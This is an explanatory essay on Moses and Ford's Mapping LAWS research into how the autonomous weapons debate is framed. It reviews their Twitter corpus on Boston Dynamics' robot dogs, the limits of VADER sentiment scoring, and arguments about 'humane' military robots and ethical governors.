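# Jeremy Moses and Geoffrey Ford on the language of the autonomous weapons debate

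## What did Moses and Ford set out to study?

Jeremy Moses and Geoffrey Ford are researchers at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, New Zealand, who study the language people use about autonomous weapons. Moses is a scholar of international relations. Ford is a political scientist who writes software to collect and search large bodies of text. In 2020 they and a colleague, Amy Fletcher, began a project called "Issue Mapping and Analysing the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Debate", or Mapping LAWS for short. They set out to study who takes part in the debate, where, and in what words.

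### The weapons and the people who argue about them

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Scholars of international politics such as Bode, Huelss, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2023) define them similarly. The Australian Human Rights Commission describes them as systems that identify and attack targets "without human involvement". The Australian disarmament group SafeGround cites that wording in *Degrees of Defence* and adds that there is still no settled definition.

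The differences matter when they are applied to a real weapon. In 1943 the United States first used the Mark 24 Fido, a torpedo that homed in on German submarines with microphones. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, gives it as an early example of a weapon that finds and attacks its target automatically. If Fido counts, navies have had autonomous weapons for more than eighty years, and a ban on all such weapons would cover equipment that few people calling for one have in mind. A government could sign the ban without giving up any weapons it has now if only some future thinking machine counts. Much of the debate does concern machines that nobody has built yet. The Berlin research institute HIIG, presenting *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), describes the subject as a blend of existing military technology and visions of what it may later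 do.

Around a dozen countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Israel, were developing autonomous weapons when the project began, according to the University of Canterbury's *Marsden Fund grant supports UC study on ‘killer robots’ debate* (2020). About 28 others wanted the weapons banned in advance, Fletcher told New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, in *Killer robot ethical and legal debate under the microscope* (2020). States have discussed the weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 1980. In November 2025, Schwarz and Dorsey report, 156 states voted for a General Assembly resolution expressing concern about them. Campaigners put pressure on states, militaries write doctrine and ethics guidelines, companies build and advertise the weapons, and academics advise or criticise all of these groups.

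### Why the wording matters

A frame is a way of describing an issue that emphasizes some features and leaves out others. Suppose a four-legged robot walks into a building ahead of a squad of soldiers. A campaigner who calls it a "killer robot" leaves out the soldier who would otherwise go in first. This description raises the question of whether anyone should be allowed to build the robot, and a ban looks like a natural answer. If an officer instead calls it "life-saving", leaving out whoever is inside the building, the question becomes how soon the army can have more of them, and a ban looks like a danger to the troops. Both speakers can leave these people out without saying anything false.

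People were already using both frames when the project started. Fletcher, summing up the debate for the University of Canterbury, reported that supporters expect better targeting, fewer civilian deaths and less risk to soldiers, while opponents fear machines that kill without human oversight, in wars that move too fast for international rules to keep up. On RNZ she described a stronger version of the supporters' case, in which robots fight only other robots and hardly any people die. She also pointed out that most present wars are between technologically sophisticated states and much poorer countries, so there would often be no robots on the other side.

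The campaigners' own term, "killer robot", also has a drawback because it brings to mind *The Terminator*. Fletcher pointed out that a weapon can be precise and lethal with far less intelligence than the film's robot has. People who expect such a robot may well overlook a drone that picks a target and blows itself up beside it.

A frame does not settle what a law says. States also have military interests, allies and budgets, and a phrase can be common in a debate without changing any votes. Words more directly affect the scope of a rule, because a treaty has to name what it forbids. They also affect which demands sound alike. Human Rights Watch (2018), for instance, told a CCW meeting that for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a requirement of "meaningful human control" (the idea that people must keep a real say over the use of force) and a prohibition were "two sides of the same coin".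 It added that the control had to be truly meaningful. A government could accept the phrase but read "meaningful" more loosely and keep building autonomous weapons.

To study wording of this sort without cherry-picking quotations, a researcher needs a corpus, a body of texts collected by stated rules so that a computer can search them and count their words. Ford had already built one for his doctorate, described in *Corpus construction*, from New Zealand's parliamentary debates. It contains 57 million words and is annotated so that users can compare speakers and parties and follow changes over time. A researcher can use such a corpus to check, for example, whether a party began using a phrase in a given year.

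Corpus-assisted discourse analysis combines counts and searches over a corpus with close reading to study how language presents an issue. Both are needed because a computer can find every use of the word "control" in a set of military documents, but somebody has to read the sentences to learn whether the writer is promising that people will control the machine, demanding it, or explaining that the machine will give the army better control of the battlefield.

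### The project and its money

The Marsden Fund, which the New Zealand government pays for, funds Mapping LAWS. It supports projects that researchers propose themselves and does not tie them to the government's social or economic priorities. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Marsden Fund 2019 Update* (2019) gives a success rate of 10.7% for that year, with 125 projects sharing about NZ$83.7 million. Royal Society Te Apārangi, which administers the fund, lists the project in *Marsden Fund awards 2019* (2019) as number 19-UOC-068, with NZ$842,000 before tax. It was one of six three-year standard grants that the University of Canterbury (2019) announced in that round. So neither a defence ministry nor a campaign group commissioned the work, though both pay for a good deal of research in this field.

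Moses and Ford's stated aim was to map the debate over autonomous weapons. When the University of Canterbury introduced the project in February 2020, it wrote that nobody had yet tried to do this systematically across "academic, intergovernmental, corporate and social media domains". That is a press office's claim, and it depends mostly on the word "systematic", since scholars had been writing about the campaign against these weapons for years. But it is sensible to study these domains together, because a delegate's statement in Geneva, an army's ethics guidelines, a robot maker's promotional video and a joke on Twitter rarely refer to one another but may use the same phrases, which someone who reads only the diplomatic record would miss.

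The team planned to use text-mining tools, some of which Ford had developed, and hoped the results would be useful to regulators. The project was planned to last three years from 2020, but it went on longer. The University of Canterbury advertised a project workshop, held in 2023, on experts and expertise in the debate over new weapons, and at the end of that year its *Visualizing the Lethal Autonomous Weapons or ‘Killer Robots’ Debate* (2023) still described the mapping in the present tense. By then the team had identified ethical, legal, strategic, geopolitical and cultural issues, though this list doesn't show which issues dominate or who raises them.

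(The university's publicity for the project has frames of its own, incidentally. Both announcements put autonomous weapons in a line with gunpowder and nuclear weapons, as the next revolution in warfare, and both have "killer robots" in the title. A project that studies such language evidently cannot keep it out of its own press releases.)

### What Ford collected

Ford writes that he made several corpora on autonomous weapons for the project, drawn from military, political, activist, academic, media and "other" discourse. This one-sentence description is the fullest public account of the material, and it gives no word counts, dates, list of sources or selection criteria. Ford does give the size, version and annotations for the parliamentary corpus.

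It is hard, then, to judge how much of the 2020 plan the collected texts cover. The plan named corporate and social media sources. Ford's sentence mentions neither, though "other" may well include them, and the pair later published a study of tweets about robot dogs. "Political" could mean speeches in parliaments, statements at the UN, or both. It is also unclear whether the texts are all in English, which would matter a great deal because Russia and China are leading parties in the debate. In 2023 the University of Canterbury promised to share the project's insights with the public and to find ways of visualising the data for different audiences. That falls short of promising to release the texts, and outsiders cannot repeat a count without the texts or at least a description of them.

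### The people

Moses came to the subject from the ethics of war. His research note lists realism, pacifism, humanitarianism and military technology as particular interests, along with a book called *Sovereignty and Responsibility*. Realism explains what states do by power and interest, and tends to distrust the moral reasons they give. Pacifism rejects all or nearly all war. Humanitarianism is the concern to relieve suffering, which governments sometimes cite to justify force. This background shows in the choice of topics. A military or manufacturer that presents an armed robot as a way of saving lives is making a humanitarian argument for a weapon, and a writer with Moses's interests is likely to ask whose lives it would save and who benefits from the argument.

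Ford worked as a software developer from 2000 to 2013, mainly on web technologies, before moving to research on New Zealand's political parties and their rhetoric. He now both does text analysis and teaches it at Canterbury. He built the project's corpora, though sources differ on his formal position. The funder doesn't list him as an investigator, he describes himself as an associate investigator, and the University of Canterbury listed him as a postdoctoral fellow.

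Fletcher held the grant jointly with Moses, as the second principal investigator, and did much of the early work of explaining the project to the press. She researches disruptive technologies and their effects on society. By April 2022 she had left Canterbury for the United States, where she worked as an independent scholar and remained a co-investigator, according to the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs notice *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Future Warfare* (2022).

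Sian Troath, the fourth member, joined as a postdoctoral fellow from Flinders University in Australia. According to the University of Canterbury's *Mapping LAWS project welcomes Dr Sian Troath to UC*, she was to map the Australian debate, work out what it meant for alliances, and examine how arms manufacturers use the language of trust to sell new technology.

Moses and Ford did more than map the debate. Moses shared a platform with Edwina Hughes of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to discuss the challenges of regulating the weapons. On the same day, the University of Canterbury reported, he and Ford spoke to a public audience about contested ideas of human control. Their newspaper-style articles also take positions, as the titles below show. The pair are best read as critics with a method, which is a respectable role, rather than as neutral surveyors.

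### What the project published

The team's main publications on autonomous weapons run from 2021 to 2024:

- 2021: Moses and Ford, *See Spot save lives*, in the journal *Digital War*, on fear, humanitarianism and war in the development of robot dogs.
- May 2021: Moses and Ford, *Is 'Spot' a good dog?*, a short article on the same subject for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.
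- August 2021: Moses, Ford and Troath, *New Zealand could take a global lead*, also for The Conversation, on the country's hesitant policy.
- July 2022, in print 2023: Troath, *The development of robotics and autonomous systems in Australia*, in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*.
- August 2022: Troath, *What will Australia’s pursuit of ‘killer robots’ do to the trans-Tasman alliance?*, for The Conversation.
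- 2023: Moses and Ford, *Encoding the Enemy*, in the journal *Global Society*, on the politics of "ethical" algorithmic war.
- 2023: Moses and Troath, *AUKUS is already trialling autonomous weapons systems*, on New Zealand's policy and the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.
- June 2024: Troath, *Trusting technology to wage war*, in *Critical Military Studies*, on the language of trust and ethics in British, American and Australian military documents.

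Troath's articles are part of the same discussion, and in the first she thanks Moses and Ford for their feedback and the Marsden Fund for funding, but the conclusions are her own. Moses and Ford's joint research consists of two journal articles, *See Spot save lives* and *Encoding the Enemy*. Neither is a corpus study of what states have said at the UN, although the plan included the "intergovernmental" part of the debate from the start.

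## How do they turn texts into evidence, and what did the robot-dog study find?

Only one of the project's collections has been publicly described in detail, a corpus of tweets about robot dogs. Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, began posting videos of its four-legged robots in 2008 and put one of them, the yellow Spot, on public sale in 2019. In the videos Spot dances, climbs stairs and pulls a rickshaw. A February 2018 video of two Spots working together to open a door and walk through it had more than 140 million views by 2021. In *See Spot save lives*, Moses and Ford (2021) asked how people on Twitter had reacted to these robots over thirteen years. Nobody had yet shown Spot using lethal force, and in most applications a person steered it by remote control, so people were tweeting about what they imagined as much as what they saw.

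### Collecting the tweets

Ford collected the tweets with software that queried Twitter's API, which let programs request the site's data. Each tweet had to name Boston Dynamics or its account and contain at least one general term ("quadruped", "quadrupedal", "dog", "dogs") or the name of a particular robot ("spot", "spotmini", "alphadog", "littledog", "bigdog", "ls-3", "cheetah"). The pair left out retweets, because copies of a few viral posts would otherwise have filled much of the corpus. This produced 117,215 tweets from May 2007 to August 2020. They used the 88,970 in English (75.9%) for the rest of the analysis.

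Requiring the company's name excludes tweets about real dogs, but it also excludes anybody who wrote "that robot dog is terrifying" without knowing who made it. The list omits "robot", so a tweet like "Boston Dynamics taught its robot to open doors, run" would be missing. It also omits WildCat, a fast quadruped that the company showed in 2013. "Spot" is an ordinary English word, so a tweet calling a Boston Dynamics video "spot on" would be included. The people whose tweets remain are probably more interested in technology than most, since they know a robot maker by name.

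Leaving out retweets makes sense for a study of vocabulary but is less helpful for measuring opinion, because a joke that thousands of people retweeted counts the same as one that nobody read.

Moses and Ford chose Twitter because its API let researchers reach back over a long period. That is a good practical reason, but the choice leaves out Facebook and the comments on YouTube, where the videos were posted. The door video's views outnumber that month's tweets by about 16,000 to one. The article also gives no count of the accounts behind the tweets and no breakdown by age, sex or country. Moses and Ford therefore claim too much when they write of the "public mind", since their corpus represents English-speaking Twitter users who commented on one company's robots.

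### Counting by month

The simplest of their three analyses was a count of tweets per month. They then looked at what had happened in the busiest months.

| Month | Tweets | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | 9,797 | Video introducing the first Spot |
| February 2018 | 8,605 | Door-opening video |
| June 2016 | 8,491 | Video introducing the smaller SpotMini, later renamed Spot |
| May 2018 | 6,546 | Video of Spot navigating autonomously |
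| November 2017 | 5,310 | Video of the redesigned Spot |
| October 2018 | 4,893 | Videos of Spot dancing and on a building site |
| June 2020 | 4,791 | Video and list price for Spot |
| December 2013 | 4,774 | News that Google's parent company had bought Boston Dynamics |
| May 2020 | 4,152 | News of Spot herding sheep in New Zealand and broadcasting COVID-19 rules in a Singapore park |
| September 2019 | 3,822 | Video announcing Spot for lease |

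Eight of the ten months coincided with the company's videos and the other two with news stories. The ten months account for 61,181 tweets, or 69% of the English corpus. Moses and Ford interpret this as a marketing success, since outlets such as CNN and Wired shared the videos and Twitter users copied the headlines.

The count would be stronger evidence if the article reported how many of the quiet months also had a video release, since Boston Dynamics releases videos fairly often. But the other 150 months average fewer than 200 tweets each, so a jump to several thousand in the month of a release is hard to attribute to chance.

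### How VADER scores a tweet

Moses and Ford measured feeling with sentiment analysis, which automatically scores texts as positive, neutral or negative. They used VADER (Valence Aware Dictionary and sEntiment Reasoner), an open-source program built for social media. It relies on a list of about 7,500 words, emoticons and abbreviations. Ten people rated each item from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and the average became the item's value. For example, "good" has a value of 1.9 and "great" has a value of 3.1.

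VADER looks up each word in a tweet and adjusts its value by a few rules. "Very" strengthens the next word by about 0.29. "Not" multiplies it by −0.74, so that "not good" comes out negative. An exclamation mark adds about 0.29 in whichever direction the tweet already leans. The program then adds everything up. A tweet full of strong words could reach a large total, so VADER squeezes the sum, S, into the range from −1 to 1. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, set out the formula:

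compound score = S / √(S² + 15)

By the usual convention, a tweet counts as positive if it scores 0.05 or more, negative if it scores −0.05 or less, and neutral if it scores in between. A tweet with no listed words scores zero, so it counts as neutral even if its writer was alarmed.

The phrase "awesome and horrible" scores as positive. "Awesome" is worth 3.1, according to Kelber's teaching notebook *Sentiment Analysis*, "horrible" is worth −2.5 in the published list, and "and" has no value. The sum is 0.6, and 0.6 / √(0.36 + 15) is about 0.15. In a monthly total, this tweet therefore looks the same as one that only praises the robot. "Awesome and terrifying" would also score as positive with "terrifying" at any rating down to −2.9.

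Replacing "and" with "but" changes the result from positive to negative. VADER halves the values before a "but" and multiplies those after it by 1.5, which gives 1.55 − 3.75 = −2.2 and a score of about −0.49. That may well be right, since people often put what matters to them after the "but". Still, a writer's choice of conjunction can decide whether a mixed tweet counts as positive or negative.

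Mixed feelings are lost only at the last step, when the analyst sorts tweets by their compound score. VADER also calculates the positive and negative shares of a text, which are 48% and 41% for "awesome and horrible". An analyst could use these shares to count mixed tweets separately. Moses and Ford report only the three standard classes, although they found that mixed feelings were common.

The classification also depends on the cut-offs. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, a page of the tool's documentation, gives them as 0.5 and −0.5, ten times as far from zero. Those values would make "awesome and horrible" neutral. The main text of the robot-dog article doesn't state which values the authors used.

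### What the scores showed

By VADER's reckoning people liked the robots. Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones in 103 of 117 months, or 88%. (May 2007 to August 2020 is 160 months. The article's graph shows sentiment only for months with at least 50 tweets, so the missing 43 are presumably the quiet ones.)

In February 2018, the month of the door video, more tweets were negative (35.5%) than positive (28.0%). In April 2020, 55.8% were positive. Many people were then reacting to reports that hospitals were using Spot to triage patients and keep medical workers away from COVID-19.

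The figure of 103 months is less decisive than it sounds. It gives a month with 50 tweets the same weight as February 2015, which had 9,797, and the article doesn't report what share of all the tweets was positive. The graph plots the monthly shares, but the article gives exact percentages for only two months, so readers have to judge by eye how narrow the lead usually was and how much error it would take to change the result.

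### Reading the words in context

Moses and Ford call sentiment analysis "a somewhat blunt tool", and their third analysis looked at the words behind the scores. In *Text analysis*, Ford explains that he extended VADER to show which words contributed most to the results across many tweets. The negative words included terms for fear ("terrifying", "scary"), war and death ("battle", "kill"), dystopia ("doomed") and moral judgement ("evil"). The positive words included "awesome", "cool", "help", "innovation" and "love".

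They then read these words in concordances. A concordance lists every occurrence of a word or phrase in a corpus, each with the words around it, so that a reader can see how people use it. The concordance for "and terrifying" shows the phrase following "exciting", "hilarious", "adorable" and several other compliments. People often wrote mixed tweets of this kind, like those in the worked example.

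Sarcasm was another recurring feature. One tweet begins "Great, just great" and predicts that herds of robot dogs will roam the Earth after humanity's dominance has ended. VADER scored it as positive. The two uses of "great" add up to 6.2, which alone would give a score of about 0.85, close to the top of the scale.

Many of the jokes also depended on films and television, which a list of emotional words doesn't cover. The corpus mentions *Black Mirror*, a dystopian television series, 1,041 times, and "Metalhead", its episode about a killer robot dog, 330 times. *Terminator* appears 400 times. One person claimed to love the robot dogs and welcome them "as our inevitable future overlords", and VADER counted the word "love" as positive. Another wrote "Good question", asked why Google wanted robots, and added the hashtag #Skynet, after the murderous computer network in *Terminator*. VADER scores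 "good" at 1.9 and treats a double question mark as emphasis, so the punctuation that conveyed the writer's suspicion raised the score further. The hashtag had no effect because, as Hutto and colleagues note in their code, the program ignores hashtags, even one like #terrifying.

Even plain words such as "like" and "friend" were hard to interpret. About a third of the uses of "like" were in phrases such as "looks like" or "walks like", often because the robot moves like a dog, and these don't show whether the writer was fond of it. "Friend" appeared in the phrase "military's best friend".

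The authors concluded that the totals probably overstate positive and neutral feeling and understate negative feeling. Their examples support this, and it is easy to see how it would happen. But they call the patterns "common" or "recurring" without counting most of them, and the counts they do give are modest. Tweets containing *Black Mirror*, "Metalhead" or *Terminator* would make up about 2% of the English corpus if none contained more than one of these titles. Other tweets used references such as "Skynet" and "Sarah Connor", but film jokes would have to be much more common than this to change the overall picture by themselves.

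Other errors make texts score as more negative than they are. The article lists "savage" among the negative words of war and death, so any tweet that named Adam Savage, the television presenter who got Spot to pull his rickshaw, would have scored lower. "Fight" is on the same list, and in 2020 Boston Dynamics was promoting Spot as a way to "fight COVID-19". Moses and Ford don't say how often the words were used in these ways, so it is unclear how far these errors offset the ones they describe.

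Of the 300 uses of "doomed", 154 quote a single line, "Let's face it, we're doomed", from a 2012 article about the Cheetah robot on the technology site Engadget. More than half of this apparent public dread was therefore a journalist's joke that people had shared. Excluding retweets didn't remove it, because a headline pasted into a new tweet counts as an original tweet. Moses and Ford point this out themselves, which is one of the best things in the study. It somewhat weakens their earlier popular article in The Conversation, *Is Spot a good dog?*, which lists "doomed" as one of three noticeably prominent words.

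### How much the reading can correct

A researcher can use a concordance to see that a word doesn't mean what the program assumes, but not to estimate how often the program is wrong. Researchers look up words that already seem interesting, and these searches never return tweets with no listed words. To estimate the error rate, they would have to draw tweets at random, have two or more people label them without seeing the program's scores, and compare the labels with the scores. About 500 tweets would be enough to estimate the rate to within four or five percentage points. The main text of the article reports no such check.

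VADER's developers did test it on about 4,200 tweets, and it classified them as positive, negative or neutral more accurately than individual human raters did. But those tweets covered all kinds of subjects, and a corpus in which people habitually praise a machine by saying it will kill them is much harder to classify.

Anyone doing such a check would also have to decide how to classify the jokes. VADER scores a tweet as negative when somebody writes "we're doomed" under a video of Spot dancing to a Justin Timberlake song. Moses and Ford treat such posts as real negativity expressed through dark humour. Another reader might think the writer is playing with a film cliché and would happily watch the next video. The surrounding words don't settle this, and two careful annotators could easily disagree. If most of these posts are only jokes, the scores may overstate hostility instead.

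If the authors are right that VADER leans towards the positive, the finding for February 2018 gets stronger, because negative tweets came out ahead despite that bias, while the finding of 103 positive months gets weaker. The door video may not be the only reason for the negative tweets in February 2018, since "Metalhead" had come out only a couple of months earlier and many viewers had a killer robot dog fresh in their minds. The high score for April 2020 is the most doubtful of the three results, because news about hospitals contains words like "help", and a person who shares such a headline hasn't necessarily warmed to the robot.

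The corpus also stops in August 2020, more than a year before another company, Ghost Robotics, exhibited a robot dog with a rifle on its back. Moses and Ford mention a strong negative response to that robot on Twitter, but their figures don't measure it.

### What language models have changed

A researcher starting today would probably use a large language model, which processes a whole post, whereas VADER adds up scores for single words. In *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025), such models matched the majority label on 81% to 89% of posts from two online health communities. Adding a few expert examples to the instructions raised accuracy by up to three percentage points. In *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025), the researchers gave the model the post that each Reddit comment was answering, because the comments are short. This should help with sarcasm in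 particular. If a model is given the post about a dancing robot that prompted the reply "we're doomed", it has the same clue as a human reader. Neither study tested jokes about robots, and posts on the health forums are more earnest than those on Twitter.

Newer classifiers still need checking. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) tested VADER and other word lists alongside nine language models, and found the bias its title describes. This could matter for a corpus about robots if men wrote most of it, but nobody has counted how much of it they wrote. A current model would very likely handle "Great, just great" better than VADER did. But it wouldn't come with an open list of word values like the one Ford used to trace the scores back to particular words. The researcher would also still have to label a few hundred tweets by hand to find out how often the model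 was wrong.

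## Why do they distrust promises of humane and ethical military machines?

In the second half of *See Spot save lives*, Moses and Ford argue that people find military robots easier to accept when the same phrase, "save lives", is used for rescue work, industry and war. American military researchers wrote in 1999 that battlefield robots could save lives, and Boston Dynamics promoted Spot the same way during the pandemic. In 2021 the head of a company that had just exhibited a robot dog with a rifle said it would be something to be proud of if his robots had saved one life. Two years after that paper, *Encoding the Enemy* examined a more ambitious promise, that algorithms could make war itself more ethical.

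### From BigDog to Spot

Spot began as a military project. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for BigDog, a robot reportedly begun in 2003 to carry soldiers' gear over ground too rough for wheels or tracks. DARPA then paid for a bigger version, the Legged Squad Support System, but dropped it by late 2015 because it was too noisy. Meanwhile, Boston Dynamics had built smaller and faster robots, also with substantial DARPA funding, which led to the first Spot in February 2015. US Marines tried it that year as a scout ahead of a room-clearing exercise. Moses and Ford found no later use of the company's robots by the US military, though Spot took part in a French military exercise in 2021 and police forces in Massachusetts and New York tried it out.

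The company also changed owners. Google bought it in 2013 and planned to honour its existing military contracts but not to become a military contractor itself. The Japanese investor SoftBank took over in 2017, and the carmaker Hyundai in 2021. By then the company was selling Spot for inspecting building sites and factories.

Marc Raibert, the company's founder, disliked how the press wrote about the robots. In 2019 he told a conference that he was "really bothered" by the word "terrifying", and he blamed science fiction for the fear. He had said in 2013 that YouTube was a great way to market robots because "you show what you want to show". After the hospital reports of 2020, Raibert said that the pandemic had opened many people's minds to robots.

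### Whose lives?

Eric Krotkov and John Blitch made the military case for robots in 1999. Blitch, a former US Army Special Forces commander, was then running a DARPA programme on small mobile robots. They argued that robots can save soldiers' lives by doing dangerous jobs in their place, and can reduce their risk by scouting ahead. They added that anything that makes a force more effective also saves lives, because a more effective force suffers fewer casualties.

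That last step would also imply that a better machine gun saves lives, since it makes a force more effective. The reasoning works only because it counts one side's casualties and leaves out the people the more effective force kills. Moses and Ford quote the passage without making this objection, but it is probably their best single piece of evidence, because it shows a military writer describing fighting power in humanitarian terms.

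Blitch later worked on what he called "rescue robots" for collapsed buildings. The move was natural because both jobs need much the same machine. A robot that can climb stairs and cope with rubble and bad radio contact is useful both to firefighters and to soldiers who expect a gunman on the next floor. So the shared language partly reflects shared engineering, and people can say "save lives" about both uses without meaning to mislead.

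Ghost Robotics, a competitor founded in 2016, has been much more open about the military use of its robots. The Australian Army and the US Air Force both tried its four-legged Vision 60, and one Air Force contract, held with the security firm ARES, was worth up to $950 million, though actual orders may have come to far less. Early in 2020 the chief executive, Jiren Parikh, said the robot could do anything from guarding a perimeter to "actually destroying a target". In October 2021 the company exhibited a Vision 60 with a rifle at a US Army association's conference. After the angry response on Twitter, Parikh played down the robot's autonomy, said he supported regulating LAWS, and talked about saving lives. He also said people would get used to such robots, as they had to armed drones, and that "they just have to be socialized".

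### How much of the argument is inference

The money, the trials, the videos and the executives' remarks are all on the record, and Raibert acknowledged the wish to make people less afraid. Moses and Ford go further and suggest that the friendly image also serves to make military use acceptable. They take the idea partly from Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Kjersti Lohne, who argued in 2014 that drone makers presented their products as humanitarian to find new customers and gain legitimacy. Moses and Ford say only that this is "at least arguable" for Spot, which seems about right, though elsewhere in the article they write more flatly of public sentiment being manipulated.

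Commercial motives could also explain Boston Dynamics' behaviour. It wanted to sell robots to construction firms and power stations, where managers don't want machines that frighten the staff. That would be enough to account for the dancing videos even if nobody at the company had thought about war.

The Ghost Robotics case is evidence both for and against Moses and Ford's argument. Parikh began talking about saving lives after the backlash over the rifle, as they would expect. But the Air Force had already dealt with the company when Parikh was still talking about destroying targets, so this military buyer evidently didn't need a humanitarian image to be interested. If the image does have an influence, it is on voters and on governments considering a ban.

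The article has little evidence about voters. Tweets about Spot were unusually positive in the month of the hospital news, but a person who likes a robot in a hospital may still object to one with a gun. Moses and Ford did not test the claim with an experiment, such as showing one group a rescue video and another an inspection video, then asking both what they think of an armed robot. Headlines from 2026 give Parikh's prediction only mixed support. Philadelphia Magazine, for example, ran Steinberg's *Philly's Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026), which mixes interest and dread as the tweets do.

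Boston Dynamics has since provided better evidence of image management than Moses and Ford had. A late 2025 version of its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* requires anyone who buys the robot for public safety to prepare a communications strategy about its public use and review it with the company. The company is therefore directly involved in how police forces present the robot, though this is still not evidence about armies.

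Moses and Ford accept that some of the life-saving uses are real, but they object that companies emphasize these uses over the others. A bomb squad's robot, for example, can approach a bomb so that a person doesn't have to. TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026) reports that the city's police bought one with a federal emergency-management grant and already plan to get a second.

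US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spot robots, and its notice lists officer safety as a benefit. In *ICE Wants a Boston Dynamics K9 Unit*, Dellinger (2026) discusses this alongside the dozens of people ICE officers have killed during President Trump's second term. The robots may well protect officers, but whether they make anyone else safer depends on how officers use them, and the notice describes their use only in terms of inspection and hazards.

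### Pledges and armed robots since 2021

In October 2022, several robot makers published an open letter against adding weapons to general-purpose robots. *Carta abierta pidiendo, casi suplicando, que no se incorporen armas* (Alvy, 2022), a post on a Spanish technology blog, lists Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree among the signers, but not Ghost Robotics.

A Unitree robot has since appeared on Chinese state television, armed and accompanying Chinese troops on an exercise, according to Martina (2026) in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*. This shows how little a maker's promise can do once somebody else owns the robot, even if Unitree neither fitted the weapon nor broke its word. Unitree sells its Go2 model for $1,600, which many buyers can afford. Martina also reports that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on research funded by the US Army. Moses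 and Ford found a similar link between military funding and a commercial product in Spot's case, but Unitree's product also reached a rival army. By June 2024, American lawmakers wanted the US military to study the threat, Shane (2024) reported in *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress*.

Boston Dynamics has at least put its promise into contracts. In 2019, its leases for Spot already forbade using the robot to physically harm or intimidate people. Under the 2025 sale terms, buyers lose the warranty if they deliberately use Spot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, as a weapon, or to enable a weapon. The standard warranty lasts twelve months, so losing it would hardly worry an army, although the company can also refuse to ship more robots to a customer who breaks the agreement. The clause also has a gap, because a Spot that scouts a building before soldiers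 storm it, as the Marines' robot did in 2015, carries no weapon and arguably enables none.

Ukraine has gone furthest with armed ground robots, though most of them don't have legs. Noone (2026), in *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*, describes how drone operators killed a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillya with three aerial drones and two ground vehicles, using heavy machine guns. People controlled the machines remotely, so they were not LAWS. When the Ukrainian military launched a competition for new designs, it said the aims were to automate the front line as far as possible and reduce risks to its personnel. The announcement carried an AI-generated picture of *Terminator*-style robots firing at human-shaped targets.

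The Ukrainian case only partly fits Moses and Ford's argument. The Ukrainian military argued that robots save lives, but it didn't use that argument to hide the killing. A country under invasion probably has less need to reassure its public about weapons, and the people at risk include that public's own relatives. Moses and Ford's account works better for companies and governments in countries at peace, where people can watch cheerful YouTube videos of a robot whose victims are still hypothetical.

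### Could a robot behave better than a soldier?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues for autonomous weapons at length in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Soldiers who are frightened, exhausted or angry about a friend's death sometimes kill people they should not. A robot feels none of this. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can risk being destroyed and wait while an unidentified figure comes closer, when a soldier might reasonably shoot.

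Arkin proposed a component called an "ethical governor". When the robot's other software picks a possible attack, the governor checks it against the laws of war and the mission's orders, and blocks any attack that would break them. Arkin didn't expect such a robot to be perfect, but he compared it with human soldiers, whose record is bad enough that an imperfect machine could improve on it.

Moses and Ford don't discuss Arkin in the robot-dog article. Their nearest answer to him there is a general argument, shared with the historian Samuel Moyn and the political theorist Maja Zehfuss, that people tolerate a war more readily when they believe their side is fighting it humanely. This could be true even if Arkin is right about every shot. Suppose robots halve the number of civilians killed in each attack, and a government that no longer fears for its own soldiers orders three times as many attacks.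 Civilian deaths then rise by half. If the government ordered only 50 percent more attacks, civilian deaths would fall by a quarter. The result depends on how many more attacks the government orders, and Moses and Ford give no figures for this.

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz dispute the value of dispassion itself, a more direct reply to Arkin than anything in the robot-dog article. They write that defenders of autonomous weapons treat systematic killing as an improvement, although it was part of some of the darkest episodes in human history. A machine that feels no anger also feels no pity, and soldiers have sometimes refused to shoot out of pity. Arkin could answer that a governor would refuse an order to massacre people because the order is illegal. But that isn't reassuring, because the people who give such orders would also have a say in the governor's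 rules.

### Who encodes the enemy?

In *Encoding the Enemy*, Moses and Ford cite Arkin, his critic Noel Sharkey, and studies of racial bias in software. They also cite four works by Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi party in 1933.

Schmitt argued in *The Concept of the Political* that politics rests on a distinction between friend and enemy. By "enemy" he meant a group that a political community is prepared to fight, whether or not its members are wicked. He thought that only the communities involved could decide who their enemies were, not a neutral third party or a rule set in advance. He was suspicious of wars in the name of humanity, because a state that claims to fight for humanity implies that its enemy is not part of it. In a 1929 essay he added that people turn to technology hoping to find neutral ground, but don't find it, since anyone can use technology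 as a weapon.

Schmitt's argument suggests a reply to Arkin that would hold however well the robot performed. An ethical governor is a rule set in advance, and its supporters present it as something like a neutral third party. Before it can check an attack, somebody has to specify which armed men are the enemy and which are allies or police. They also have to decide what makes an unarmed man a target, such as whether standing on a roof with a phone while a convoy passes is enough. Better sensors will help the robot detect the phone but won't settle whether holding it makes him an enemy. If the designers removed every racial bias from the software, it would identify the enemy more accurately, but people would still have decided who the enemy was.

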